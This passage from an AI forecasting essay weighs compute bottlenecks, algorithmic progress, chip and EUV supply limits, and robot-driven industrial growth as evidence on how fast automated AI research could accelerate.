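A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. Davidson answers that the world can run far fewer of these than ten years ago, because the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute, yet software progress hasn't slowed. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, thinks this overlooks how much "small" experiments have grown. A test on a few hundred modern chips is tiny compared with the training of GPT-4, but would have been enormous a few years earlier.

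Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. The 2050 argument requires a much less extreme event, so a slower acceleration could still be likely even if the chance of Davidson's scenario is only 10%.

### What AI companies' spending can tell us

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the formula from AI companies instead of factories. They gathered 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. Their method uses changes in prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more compute per researcher. A company that can't will hardly change the mix. In the formula, this relationship is

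ln(K/L) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

The slope σ is the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Extra labour can make up for fixed compute if σ is above 1, but there is a ceiling on what it can achieve if σ is below 1.

Compute became much cheaper over the period, but the companies bought so much more that its share of their research spending rose. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, well above 1.

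They then repeated the analysis, counting experiments the size of a frontier training run instead of raw compute, and the result reversed. Frontier runs had grown faster than compute had become cheaper, so each experiment cost more than before, even relative to wages. The companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as buyers do with something they can't replace. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, even unlimited labour wouldn't speed up research.

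Software progress depends more on growing compute if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If tests on models of a fixed size remain informative, companies can afford more of them every year. But if each test has to use, say, 1% of the compute of the largest run, falling compute prices don't make more tests affordable as long as the largest run grows as fast as prices fall. Better algorithms don't help either, because they make the test and the largest run more efficient by the same factor.

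The condition for an explosion also depends strongly on σ. If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, in which case a fixed team of human researchers could cause an explosion by themselves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu's data are too weak to settle the matter. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year. This is a particular problem for the second estimate, which holds training compute constant. Research compute is then constant too, so only the number of staff can respond to prices. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different ratio for OpenAI in 2024, when about 90% of research and development compute went to experiments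 and only 10% to final training runs. The size of the ratio wouldn't affect the estimates of σ, but a change in it over the years would. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive.

For the 2050 argument, useful experiments may not need to grow. If today's compute is enough for online learning, as Nesov thinks, researchers in the 2030s could test ideas for it on models of today's size, which would by then use a small part of their compute. He would then have less reason to require a thousandfold increase in hardware. But an estimate of the latest date shouldn't depend on small tests being informative.

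### Methods that pay off only at scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared more than 200 models and concluded that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about 22,000-fold in roughly a decade. The transformer accounted for only about a fifth of this on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years' worth of progress. The rest seemed to come steadily from other improvements.

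Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for those improvements but did not find enough of them. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its components with older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. Even with published estimates for methods they hadn't tested, the total was below a factor of 100.

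Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing progress by comparing the transformer with the LSTM, the leading design for language models before it, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend gives about 77 times at 2017 compute levels and, even for an early version of the transformer, 352 times at 2023 levels. The other big gain came from Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the progress the team could account for, again on a logarithmic scale.

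A method like the transformer can therefore produce what looks like steady progress for years after its invention. If a company trains the same kind of transformer every year and its compute grows about fourfold a year, the historical rate, the transformer's efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, even though it is no more efficient than last year's transformer. The apparent progress would drop to about 18% a year if compute grew only 1.6-fold a year, and to zero if compute didn't grow.

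Josephson's team reached a similar conclusion from a literature review and tests on a small version of GPT-2. Three improvements that work at any size made training 3.5 times as efficient. The transformer made it 10 to 50 times as efficient at large scale, and methods that depend on scale accounted for perhaps 99% of the gains. Nearly all of those methods were the transformer or its derivatives.

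Both teams worked with small models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which discusses an early version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, notes that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude of compute. LSTMs might also have scaled better if they had been tuned as carefully as today's transformers. Neither team studied reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since 2024. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, but the transformer's advantage did grow within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

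### Better data

Some software progress may depend much less on scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each period from 2019 to 2025. By 2025, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Most of the improvement in data came from collecting more web pages and filtering them better. Automated researchers could work on filtering by training many small models on different selections of pages and keeping whichever work best.

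But the gains may be smaller in large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. The supply of web pages is also finite. Patel and Han think model research contributed mainly by making larger training runs possible, for instance by keeping them stable, and their measure of efficiency doesn't capture that contribution.

Combining the newest data with the newest methods made small-scale training about 1.57 times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues give a similar figure, 1.5-fold a year, for Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale results. If efficiency tripled each year, companies could train models of fixed ability with a thousandth of the compute after about six years. At 1.5- to 1.57-fold a year, that would take 15 to 17 years. Starting in 2032, companies would reach that point between 2047 and 2049, hardly sooner than Nesov's robots could provide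 a thousandfold increase in chips. Automated researchers should beat this pace, which human researchers set, but the calculation shows how much of software's apparent advantage could disappear if compute stopped growing.

However, Epoch AI notes that models improved a lot in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and suggests that better data is the likely reason. Anson Ho, who wrote the analysis, guesses that software progress is now about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with a range of twofold to 50-fold. He still leans against a software-only explosion because he expects compute to be a strong constraint. But he gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold improvement within a year, which is inside Davidson's range.

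### Time horizons if compute slows down

With today's AI systems, progress would probably slow if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. By their rough calculation, progress could keep accelerating on fixed inputs if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain per point at about 9% since coding agents appeared, but it has been rising.

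Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in compute would mean for METR's time horizons. In their model, the horizon H depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by software efficiency A:

H ∝ (A · C)^s

Software improves according to the same kind of research equation that economists use to estimate r, except that the input is compute for experiments instead of research labour. In the long run, software then grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If compute for experiments and for training grow at the same rate g, the result is

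growth rate of H = s · (1 + λ/β) · g

Everything multiplying g is constant, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. Because software progress slows too, a compute slowdown reduces the horizon's growth more than it would if software kept improving independently.

As a check, the paper compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family are trained in nearly the same way. The horizon rose with training compute roughly as the power law predicts. This supports the link between effective compute and the horizon, but it doesn't test the more controversial assumption that software progress follows compute.

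In OpenAI's own spending projections, growth in compute slows from about 2028. Given those projections, the model predicts that it would take until 2033, instead of 2029, for AI to succeed half the time at tasks that take a person one working month. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

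The model rules out a software-only explosion by assumption, so these delays are not evidence against one. Research labour doesn't appear in its main equation, so adding ten million AI researchers would not change its results. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the model applies only until an explosion begins, if one does. In an appendix, they add human researchers and get the same result, provided that growth in the number of researchers slows along with growth in compute. That assumption is reasonable for human employees, but not for AI researchers, whose numbers can grow as software becomes more efficient.

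Time horizons have since grown much faster than the model's past ratio of horizons to compute would imply. Both had been growing three- to fourfold a year. Horizon growth then sped up, although growth in compute spending did not. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes this to new approaches such as large-scale reinforcement learning, which used only a fraction of total training compute. METR revised its tasks during this period, but most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), so the revision is unlikely to explain the whole speedup. At their latest pace, horizons would reach a working month around September 2027, about six years earlier than in the slowdown forecast.

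This shows that the ratio between the two growth rates can change quickly when companies find a new way to use their compute. It doesn't refute the forecast of a slowdown, because compute growth hasn't slowed yet. Without breakthroughs, nobody can count on another such change in the ratio, so a latest date should still assume that horizon growth slows when compute growth does.

The table starts from METR's 27 hours in November 2026. It assumes that compute grows threefold a year until the end of 2027 and 1.6-fold afterwards, as Nesov expects for the rest of the decade, and that horizons slow in proportion:

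| Horizon required | Doubling every 3.6 months before the slowdown | Doubling every 7 months before the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| One working year (2,000 hours) | Autumn 2029 | End of 2033 |
| 100 working years | Mid-2034 | End of 2042 |

Only the first of these four dates falls within Nesov's window for automating AI research. Even the later dates are optimistic if he is right that compute will grow more slowly still from about 2032. If horizon growth returned to its old pace before the slowdown and automation required 100 working years, present methods might never automate AI research without more chips. Robots couldn't supply those chips, because Nesov expects them only after AI research has been automated.

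## How fast the supply of AI chips can grow

Since 2022, AI companies have gained compute quickly, mostly because they spent more on chips and partly because chips improved. Nesov expects this growth to slow after 2028. He first focused on when spending would stop rising, but by 2026 his main reason was that factories can't make advanced chips any faster than their equipment allows.

### If spending stops rising

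Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* compares the largest systems for training a single model. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which together performed about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The largest systems of 2024 had about 100,000 of the newer H100 chips and reached 10²⁰. A site in Abilene, Texas, was due to reach about 10²¹ in 2026, with 400,000 to 500,000 next-generation Blackwell chips. By Nesov's count, this is a 160-fold increase in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

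The 2024 systems cost $4 to $5 billion each, including buildings and networking, and Nesov expected Abilene to cost $22 to $28 billion. The price of the largest system was rising about 2.35-fold a year, while computation per dollar rose about 1.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about 70% of the growth in the largest system's computation.

At that rate, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered just about plausible. In 2030 it would cost $770 billion, and he doubted that anyone would pay so much unless AI had become far more useful by then. If a company does build the 2028 system, training compute will have grown 3.55⁶ ≈ 2,000-fold in six years. If spending then stays level, compute can grow only as fast as it gets cheaper, and the next 2,000-fold gain takes

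ln(2,000) / ln(1.4) ≈ 22.6 years

This puts the end of the second increase at about 2050, which matches the date in Nesov's later argument only by coincidence.

Assuming that spending stays level for two decades is pessimistic, and Nesov relaxed that assumption in the comments on the post. The largest projects of the dot-com boom around 2000 cost $19 to $26 billion in today's money. Twenty-five years later, the biggest technology companies could invest about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If spending on AI grows by a similar factor, the second 2,000-fold gain arrives around 2045. He thought a slowdown around 2030 would bankrupt many AI companies, and that investment would then grow faster from a lower level.

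### Counting chips instead of dollars

One of the post's readers preferred to start from what chip factories produce:

training compute = performance per mm² of chip × mm² produced worldwide × share used in the run × length of the run

For the following three years, the reader expected performance to grow 1.35-fold a year, production 1.65-fold and the share used in the largest run 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of about 3.3-fold a year, close to Nesov's figure. The first two rates also appear in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

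Two of these sources of growth run out. A training run can't use more than all the world's AI chips, so its share has to stop rising. Chip production had grown quickly because AI was taking over existing factory capacity, and once AI has most of that capacity, further growth requires new factories. For the long run, the reader expected production to grow 1.3-fold a year and performance 1.2-fold, which combine to 1.56-fold a year. At that rate, a 2,000-fold gain takes about 17 years.

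Nesov found this plausible. His own figure of a 1.4-fold annual improvement in price, combined with spending that grows 10% a year, gives 1.54-fold growth a year. The methods' results differ by more than five years only if spending stays constant.

The reader suggested that falling profit margins might explain part of the difference, because Nvidia charges far more for its chips than they cost to make. Nesov replied that avoidable margins make up at most about 60% of the cost of a training system. Removing them all would save less than three of the 22.6 years, and this could happen only once. If competition removed them before 2029, the gain would also come during the years of fast growth, making the later slowdown look even sharper.

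Another reader doubted that chips would keep getting cheaper. Better chips require ever more research, which chip companies fund from sales, so improvement might nearly stop if sales levelled off. Nesov conceded that this would make the slowdown worse. He had started from the 1.4-fold trend because it had lasted so long, and he noted that research paid for in the 2020s might still produce better chips in the 2030s. But a latest date has to allow for slower improvement. If computation per dollar improved only 1.2-fold a year and spending stayed level, a 2,000-fold gain would take nearly 42 years.

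### Wafers, memory and packaging

An AI chip consists of processor dies, cut from advanced silicon wafers, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Advanced packaging joins the two. A shortage of dies, HBM or packaging capacity limits the number of finished chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Epoch calculated the number of chips from revenue, then the wafers and memory needed to make them, so an error in an assumed price or chip size would also affect these percentages. The estimate probably understates what Google and Amazon used, because it leaves out their unfinished chips.

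The four companies had only 12% of the wafers, so they could in principle have made eight times as many processor dies without new wafer factories if makers of phones and computers had given up all their wafers. Almost no packaging or memory capacity could be diverted from other products in this way, so AI chip production could grow only as fast as suppliers added capacity. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips, quickly expanded its packaging from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later.

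AI is quickly using up the spare wafers. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 12%, which also covers the 4- and 5-nanometre generations. But nearly all the main AI chips are moving to 3 nanometres, and once AI has 86% of those wafers, taking the rest would increase its supply by only about a sixth. TSMC couldn't quickly make more wafers because it had run out of cleanroom space, the dust-free halls that house its equipment.

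Memory supply is at least as tight. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and the ratio is rising towards four. Each new AI chip also carries more HBM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that even a 50% fall in sales of consumer devices would free only about 14% of the year's memory supply. A 10% fall, closer to what they expect, would free about 3%. The shortage has also made ordinary memory so profitable that manufacturers have less reason to switch production to HBM.

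TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction and expects to more than double its yearly capacity for 2-nanometre chips in 2027, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report on its October earnings call. New 3-nanometre factories should start production in Taiwan and Arizona in 2027, and in Taiwan and Japan in 2028. *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) shows how little such plans can change at short notice. TSMC raised its sales forecast for the year but left its investment budget, already a record $60 to $64 billion, unchanged.

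### Construction and power

Increasing compute takes about a year longer for each additional factor of ten. Epoch AI estimates that a company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but a new data centre takes one to two years, and a very large one, or the power plant to supply it, takes two to three. Adding equipment to an existing chip factory takes about two years, and building an advanced one from scratch takes four or five.

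Longer construction times slow growth because investors usually want to see what one round of spending earns before they pay for a much larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI, which had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but longer construction times would delay this to about 2035.

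Companies can build data centres faster when they are in a hurry. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, instead of the usual one to two years. Investors may also commit money earlier if they become confident about the returns. So construction times mostly delay growth rather than set a fixed limit on it.

Electricity does not seem likely to be the main limit either. In an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in March 2026, Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, argued that power would not hold back AI in the United States. TSMC sent teams to check construction and power supply at American data centres and reported good results. Dylan Patel expected the supply of EUV machines to be the tightest limit by 2030.

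### The number of EUV machines

Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, which factories need for both advanced processors and memory. In July, ASML (2026) expected to have capacity for about 65 standard machines in 2026. It planned to increase that by 30% for 2027, to about 85, and was considering another 30% for 2028, to about 110. Customers had already ordered nearly all of the 2027 machines, according to StatementDog's transcript of the company's call with investors, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

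Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that by October, ASML no longer expected to meet demand in 2027 or 2028. It was looking for ways to build more than planned from 2028, and some customers wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML had also started building a second large campus in Eindhoven.

Making one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, takes about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers and 170,000 memory wafers, among other inputs, according to Kandek's (2026) notes on the Dylan Patel interview. Printing the wafers for one gigawatt in a year occupies about 3.5 EUV machines. Factories had about 300 of these machines in early 2026, enough to produce about 86 gigawatts' worth of AI chips a year if they had made nothing else. All the AI chips in the world drew only a little over 10 gigawatts at the time, according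 to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

EUV machines were therefore far from being the limit in 2026, but AI is growing much faster than their number. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Because newer chips do more with each watt, the electricity they draw has probably grown about 1.9-fold a year. The following table projects both trends. It assumes 7 gigawatts of new AI chips in 2025, ASML's planned output up to 2028, and 110 machines a year after that:

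| Year | EUV machines at year's end | Most AI chips they could make in a year | New AI chips at the current growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 365 | 104 GW | 13 GW |
| 2027 | 450 | 129 GW | 25 GW |
| 2028 | 560 | 160 GW | 48 GW |
| 2029 | 670 | 191 GW | 91 GW |
| 2030 | 780 | 223 GW | 170 GW |
| 2031 | 890 | 254 GW | 330 GW |

On these rough numbers, the current pace can't last beyond about 2030, even if phone production stopped. After that, the number of machines would grow by about 14% a year. If chips also improved 1.2-fold a year, the computing power of each year's output would grow about 1.37-fold a year, close to the 1.4-fold that Nesov estimated from prices.

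Growth would probably slow before 2030, because some EUV machines will still be needed to make chips for phones and ordinary computers, and memory or cleanrooms may run short before the machines do. That fits Nesov's date of 2028 reasonably well. But the table shows that EUV machines alone don't force a slowdown that early, since in 2028 they could still make more than three times as many AI chips as the current trend requires.

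### Will manufacturers catch up?

Several commenters on *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* raised this objection. One argued that TSMC had run short of cleanrooms for 2026 and 2027 and was unlikely to make the same mistake for 2028 and 2029. Nvidia also plans faster chips, and if it fell behind, Google or Chinese manufacturers could supply chips instead.

Nesov answered that EUV machines limit the supply of chips more than factories do. He doesn't expect faster chips to help much, because transistors no longer shrink as they used to. Each new generation also needs more passes through an EUV machine per wafer. He concluded that it isn't obvious that the computing power manufactured each year will grow much faster than the number of EUV machines.

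TSMC's building programme suggests that the objection is right about cleanrooms. ASML is responding too. In Kandek's notes, ASML ships a little over 100 machines a year by 2030, but under the plan it announced four months later, it could reach that number in 2028. Even so, raising output by 30% a year is very slow compared with the 2.5-fold growth in new AI compute. If ASML kept up that pace after 2028, AI would run into the limit only about half a year later than in the table. After that, the number of machines would grow by about 27% a year instead of 14%, which would make a bigger difference.

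Nesov may be too pessimistic about what each machine can do. ASML sells upgrades that let existing machines process more wafers. Its newest machine type, High-NA, is designed to print some patterns in one pass that now take several. But TSMC doesn't plan to start using High-NA until 2030, so these machines can't do much to prevent a slowdown around that time.

### Why the total stops growing

So far these limits concern new chips. Researchers can also use older ones, so what matters to them is the total stock. If chips last L years, the stock at the end of a year is the sum of the last L years' production:

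stock(t) = output(t) + output(t − 1) + … + output(t − L + 1)

While AI chip production is rising quickly, retirements barely slow the growth of the total stock, because the chips that wear out come from years when companies made very few. A few years after production levels off, companies start to retire chips from the years of high production, and the stock stops growing.

This example uses illustrative numbers. Chips last five years, and output is 1, 3, 9 and 27 units in 2025 through 2028, then 30 units a year. The example excludes chips made before 2025.

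| Year | New chips | Retired chips | Stock | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 27 | 0 | 40 | 3.1-fold |
| 2029 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 75% |
| 2030 | 30 | 1 | 99 | 41% |
| 2031 | 30 | 3 | 126 | 27% |
| 2032 | 30 | 9 | 147 | 17% |
| 2033 | 30 | 27 | 150 | 2% |

Production nearly stops growing in 2029, but the stock more than doubles between then and 2033, so Nesov expects a second, sharper slowdown to start in about 2032 rather than in 2029.

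In the example, the stock stops growing because output stays at 30 units. If output instead grew by 20% a year after 2028, the stock's growth would fall to 20% a year by 2033 and stay there. In the long run, the stock can grow only as fast as the total computing power of each year's new chips grows. Nesov's prediction of a sharp slowdown therefore depends on how fast ASML can expand and how much chips improve in the 2030s.

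A longer chip life would delay the stall. If chips lasted seven years, the stock would level off at 210 units in 2035. Companies keep old chips while new ones are scarce. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues found that rental prices were still rising for chips almost two generations old. But a company short of electricity may replace working chips early, because new ones do more computation with the same power.

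For a while, a leading AI company's computing power can also grow faster than the world's stock of AI chips, because the company can take a larger share of that stock. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. Much of the world's AI compute still belongs to others, so OpenAI and Anthropic have room to increase their share. Once they have most of it, their compute can grow no faster than the world's total.

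### Nesov's predictions and the end of 2026

Growth hasn't slowed in the way Nesov describes, but he doesn't expect it to until 2028. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that yearly growth in new AI compute had fallen from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold, which still means a doubling every nine months. It sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Rubin chips begin. There was no such lull at Broadcom, which doubled the computing power of the chips it shipped for Google's TPU line between the second and third quarters of 2026.

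The *Compute Forecast* also looks accurate so far. It predicted that the world's stock of AI chips would be equivalent to 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. Epoch AI counted about 15 million at the start of 2026, including about 10 million added in 2025. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world will add 25 million in 2026 and about 62 million in 2027, bringing the total to just over 100 million.

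Nesov's own expectations in 2025 were too low. He thought the largest site serving a single AI company in 2028 would more likely draw 2 gigawatts than 5, with 5-gigawatt sites following between 2029 and 2031. His 2026 estimate of 10 gigawatts for a leading company at the end of 2027 covers all the company's training and research sites, so it isn't a direct test of the earlier figures. But the costs are hard to reconcile. At about $50 billion per gigawatt, a figure from the discussion below the 2025 post, 10 gigawatts would cost $500 billion, while in 2025 he considered $140 billion for a single training system in 2028 to be near the limit.

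Money turned out to be less scarce than chips. Anthropic added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February 2026, and Chiam and colleagues report that the big cloud companies would have spent more if they could have bought the hardware. Nesov changed his explanation of the slowdown accordingly, but his estimate of the growth rate after 2028 changed little. It was about 1.4-fold a year in the original calculation, 1.54-fold after the discussion with readers, and 1.6-fold in 2026.

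Financing could still become the limit again. A factory that takes four or five years to build has to pay for itself with sales in the 2030s. If AI revenue falls short of expectations before then, companies may cancel orders and ASML may never build the extra machines. Growth could then fall below 1.4-fold a year for some time, until investment recovered or robots made factories much cheaper to build.

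## Robots that build robots and a thousandfold growth in compute

Chip factories and power plants need workers to build and run them, and industry cannot manufacture workers. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) treats this as the main limit on physical production. People today consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. If robots could do the work, industry could manufacture its own workforce. Nesov relies on this to explain how compute could grow a thousandfold from the slow chip supply of the 2030s.

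### Why capable AI would make robots valuable

Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. But they couldn't see or think, so programmers had to specify every motion in advance. People could operate them remotely instead, but that made sense only where a person couldn't go, such as among radioactive material. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could operate the arms, because remote jobs already require real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction. Today's robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

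Binder also lists continual learning among such an AI's skills, and Nesov's slow learners lack it. But a company can copy a skill to all its robots once one model has learned it, so slow learning would delay the first useful robots more than it would limit their number.

Demand for robots would be enormous. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Binder expects full-sized ones to cost tens of thousands of dollars if they are made in the same volumes as cars. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock and replaced labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. A robot a quarter as productive would take less than six months.

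### How many robots there are now

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's main statistical body. The number in operation grew 9%, to 5 million, and at that rate it doubles about every eight years. China installed 354,000 of the new robots. The IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by only 5 to 10% a year through 2029, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

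Humanoid shipments are growing much faster from a tiny base, though their exact number is unknown. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists counts of 19,100 and more than 22,000 worldwide, and more than 30,000 for Chinese manufacturers alone. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000, up 432% on a year earlier. The highest count, from a Chinese industry report, is over 40,000 from China. Even the lowest count exceeds the roughly 16,000 that *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates for all of 2025.

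Most of these robots don't yet do much useful work. The Chinese report, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026), describes routine deployment at scale, but *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) describes trial factory lines. One of Nesov's readers cited *Financial Times* figures that attribute about three quarters of Chinese demand to education and research. Some of the buyers are government-backed training centres that sell their data back to the manufacturers. So the boom is good evidence that Chinese factories can expand quickly, but the demand that would start Nesov's industrial conversion has hardly begun.

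### Converting existing industry

Denain and Rivière, of Epoch AI, looked at what happened when sudden demand hit other complicated products:

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold |
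| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7-fold |

The rubber industry took four years to build, even with wartime urgency. A wartime government can order a car company to make tanks, but robot buyers have no such power over manufacturers. However, a robot that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more to investors than anything in the table.

The first step is to build factories. A new one takes six to nine months in China if cost is not a constraint and usually more than two years in the West, though refitting an American car plant can take as little as six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and perhaps 40,000 to 120,000 workers to run them, a modest number for a large industry.

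The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. The world's entire output of the scarcest types would supply about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think strong demand could raise reducer production 10- to 30-fold by 2030.

They then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. Three years later, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

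Nesov's conversion requires robot manufacturers to match the car industry's yearly revenue of two to three trillion dollars. At $30,000 per robot, they would have to sell 67 to 100 million a year. If production reached 10 million a year after three years and then grew 2.8-fold a year, as American fighter plane production did, it would reach that level about two years later, for a total of five years, the top of Nesov's range. If production were only 3 million a year after three years, the total would be more than six years.

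Five years therefore looks like a reasonable estimate for this stage, but a latest date needs a pessimistic one. There are reasons to expect a faster conversion, though. In Nesov's scenario it starts between 2030 and 2034, from a larger base. Denain and Rivière also leave out robots that help build robots, and assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run everything.

Binder simulated the same transition using data on how American industries supply one another. The simulation is more optimistic about robots, with robot production reaching tens of millions within a few years. The rest of the economy would grow more slowly. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive at first, and more people might work in factories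 than before.

### How fast robot-run industry could double

Once robots supply most of the labour, growth depends on how quickly machines can produce their own value in new machines. A simple equation shows the main influences:

g = s · v · e^(−gT)

Here g is the growth rate, v is what a unit of capital produces in a year after paying for materials and wear, s is the share of this output that goes into new capital, and T is the delay between paying for equipment and using it. If industry reinvests everything and there is no delay, doubling every year requires v ≈ 0.69, so machines must produce about 69% of their own value in a year after those expenses.

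Binder estimated the real figure from American input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and from data on the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Binder then used John von Neumann's method to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together, with each producing enough for the rest. This gives a doubling time of about a year with 2017 production methods. Robots and chips make up so little of the total that a tenfold rise in their cost would barely change the doubling time.

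Nesov's one-year doubling is thus close to what the American data imply, but Binder's other results are slower:

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All output reinvested | About 1 year |
| Allowing for construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to 2 years |

Several of these could apply at once. In the simple equation, a one-year construction delay lengthens a one-year doubling time to 1.6 years, and combining that delay with reinvesting only half lengthens it to 2.6 years. Binder thinks countries and companies would reinvest more than half to keep up with their competitors. He also calls the one-year figure conservative, because manufacturers designed the methods of 2017 around human workers.

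Forethought's researchers expect doubling times to get much shorter. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the industrial explosion into three phases. First AI directs human workers, then autonomous machines build copies of themselves, and finally industry builds with atomic precision. They discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week.

The reasoning relies partly on Wright's law, the observation that each doubling of a product's cumulative output cuts its cost by a roughly constant percentage. If robots become cheaper to make, they can copy themselves sooner. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. Ten doublings then take about four and a half years instead of ten.

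AI-directed human labour could also shorten the preceding stage, since Nesov assumes people will convert industry at their usual pace. But a latest date can't rely on either effect. Atomically precise manufacturing is the kind of invention that slow-learning AI might be bad at.

### How software, chips and production reinforce one another

While robots built more robots, AI systems would also be improving software and designing better chips, and a growing economy would pay for more of both. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models these connections as a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Growth accelerates if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

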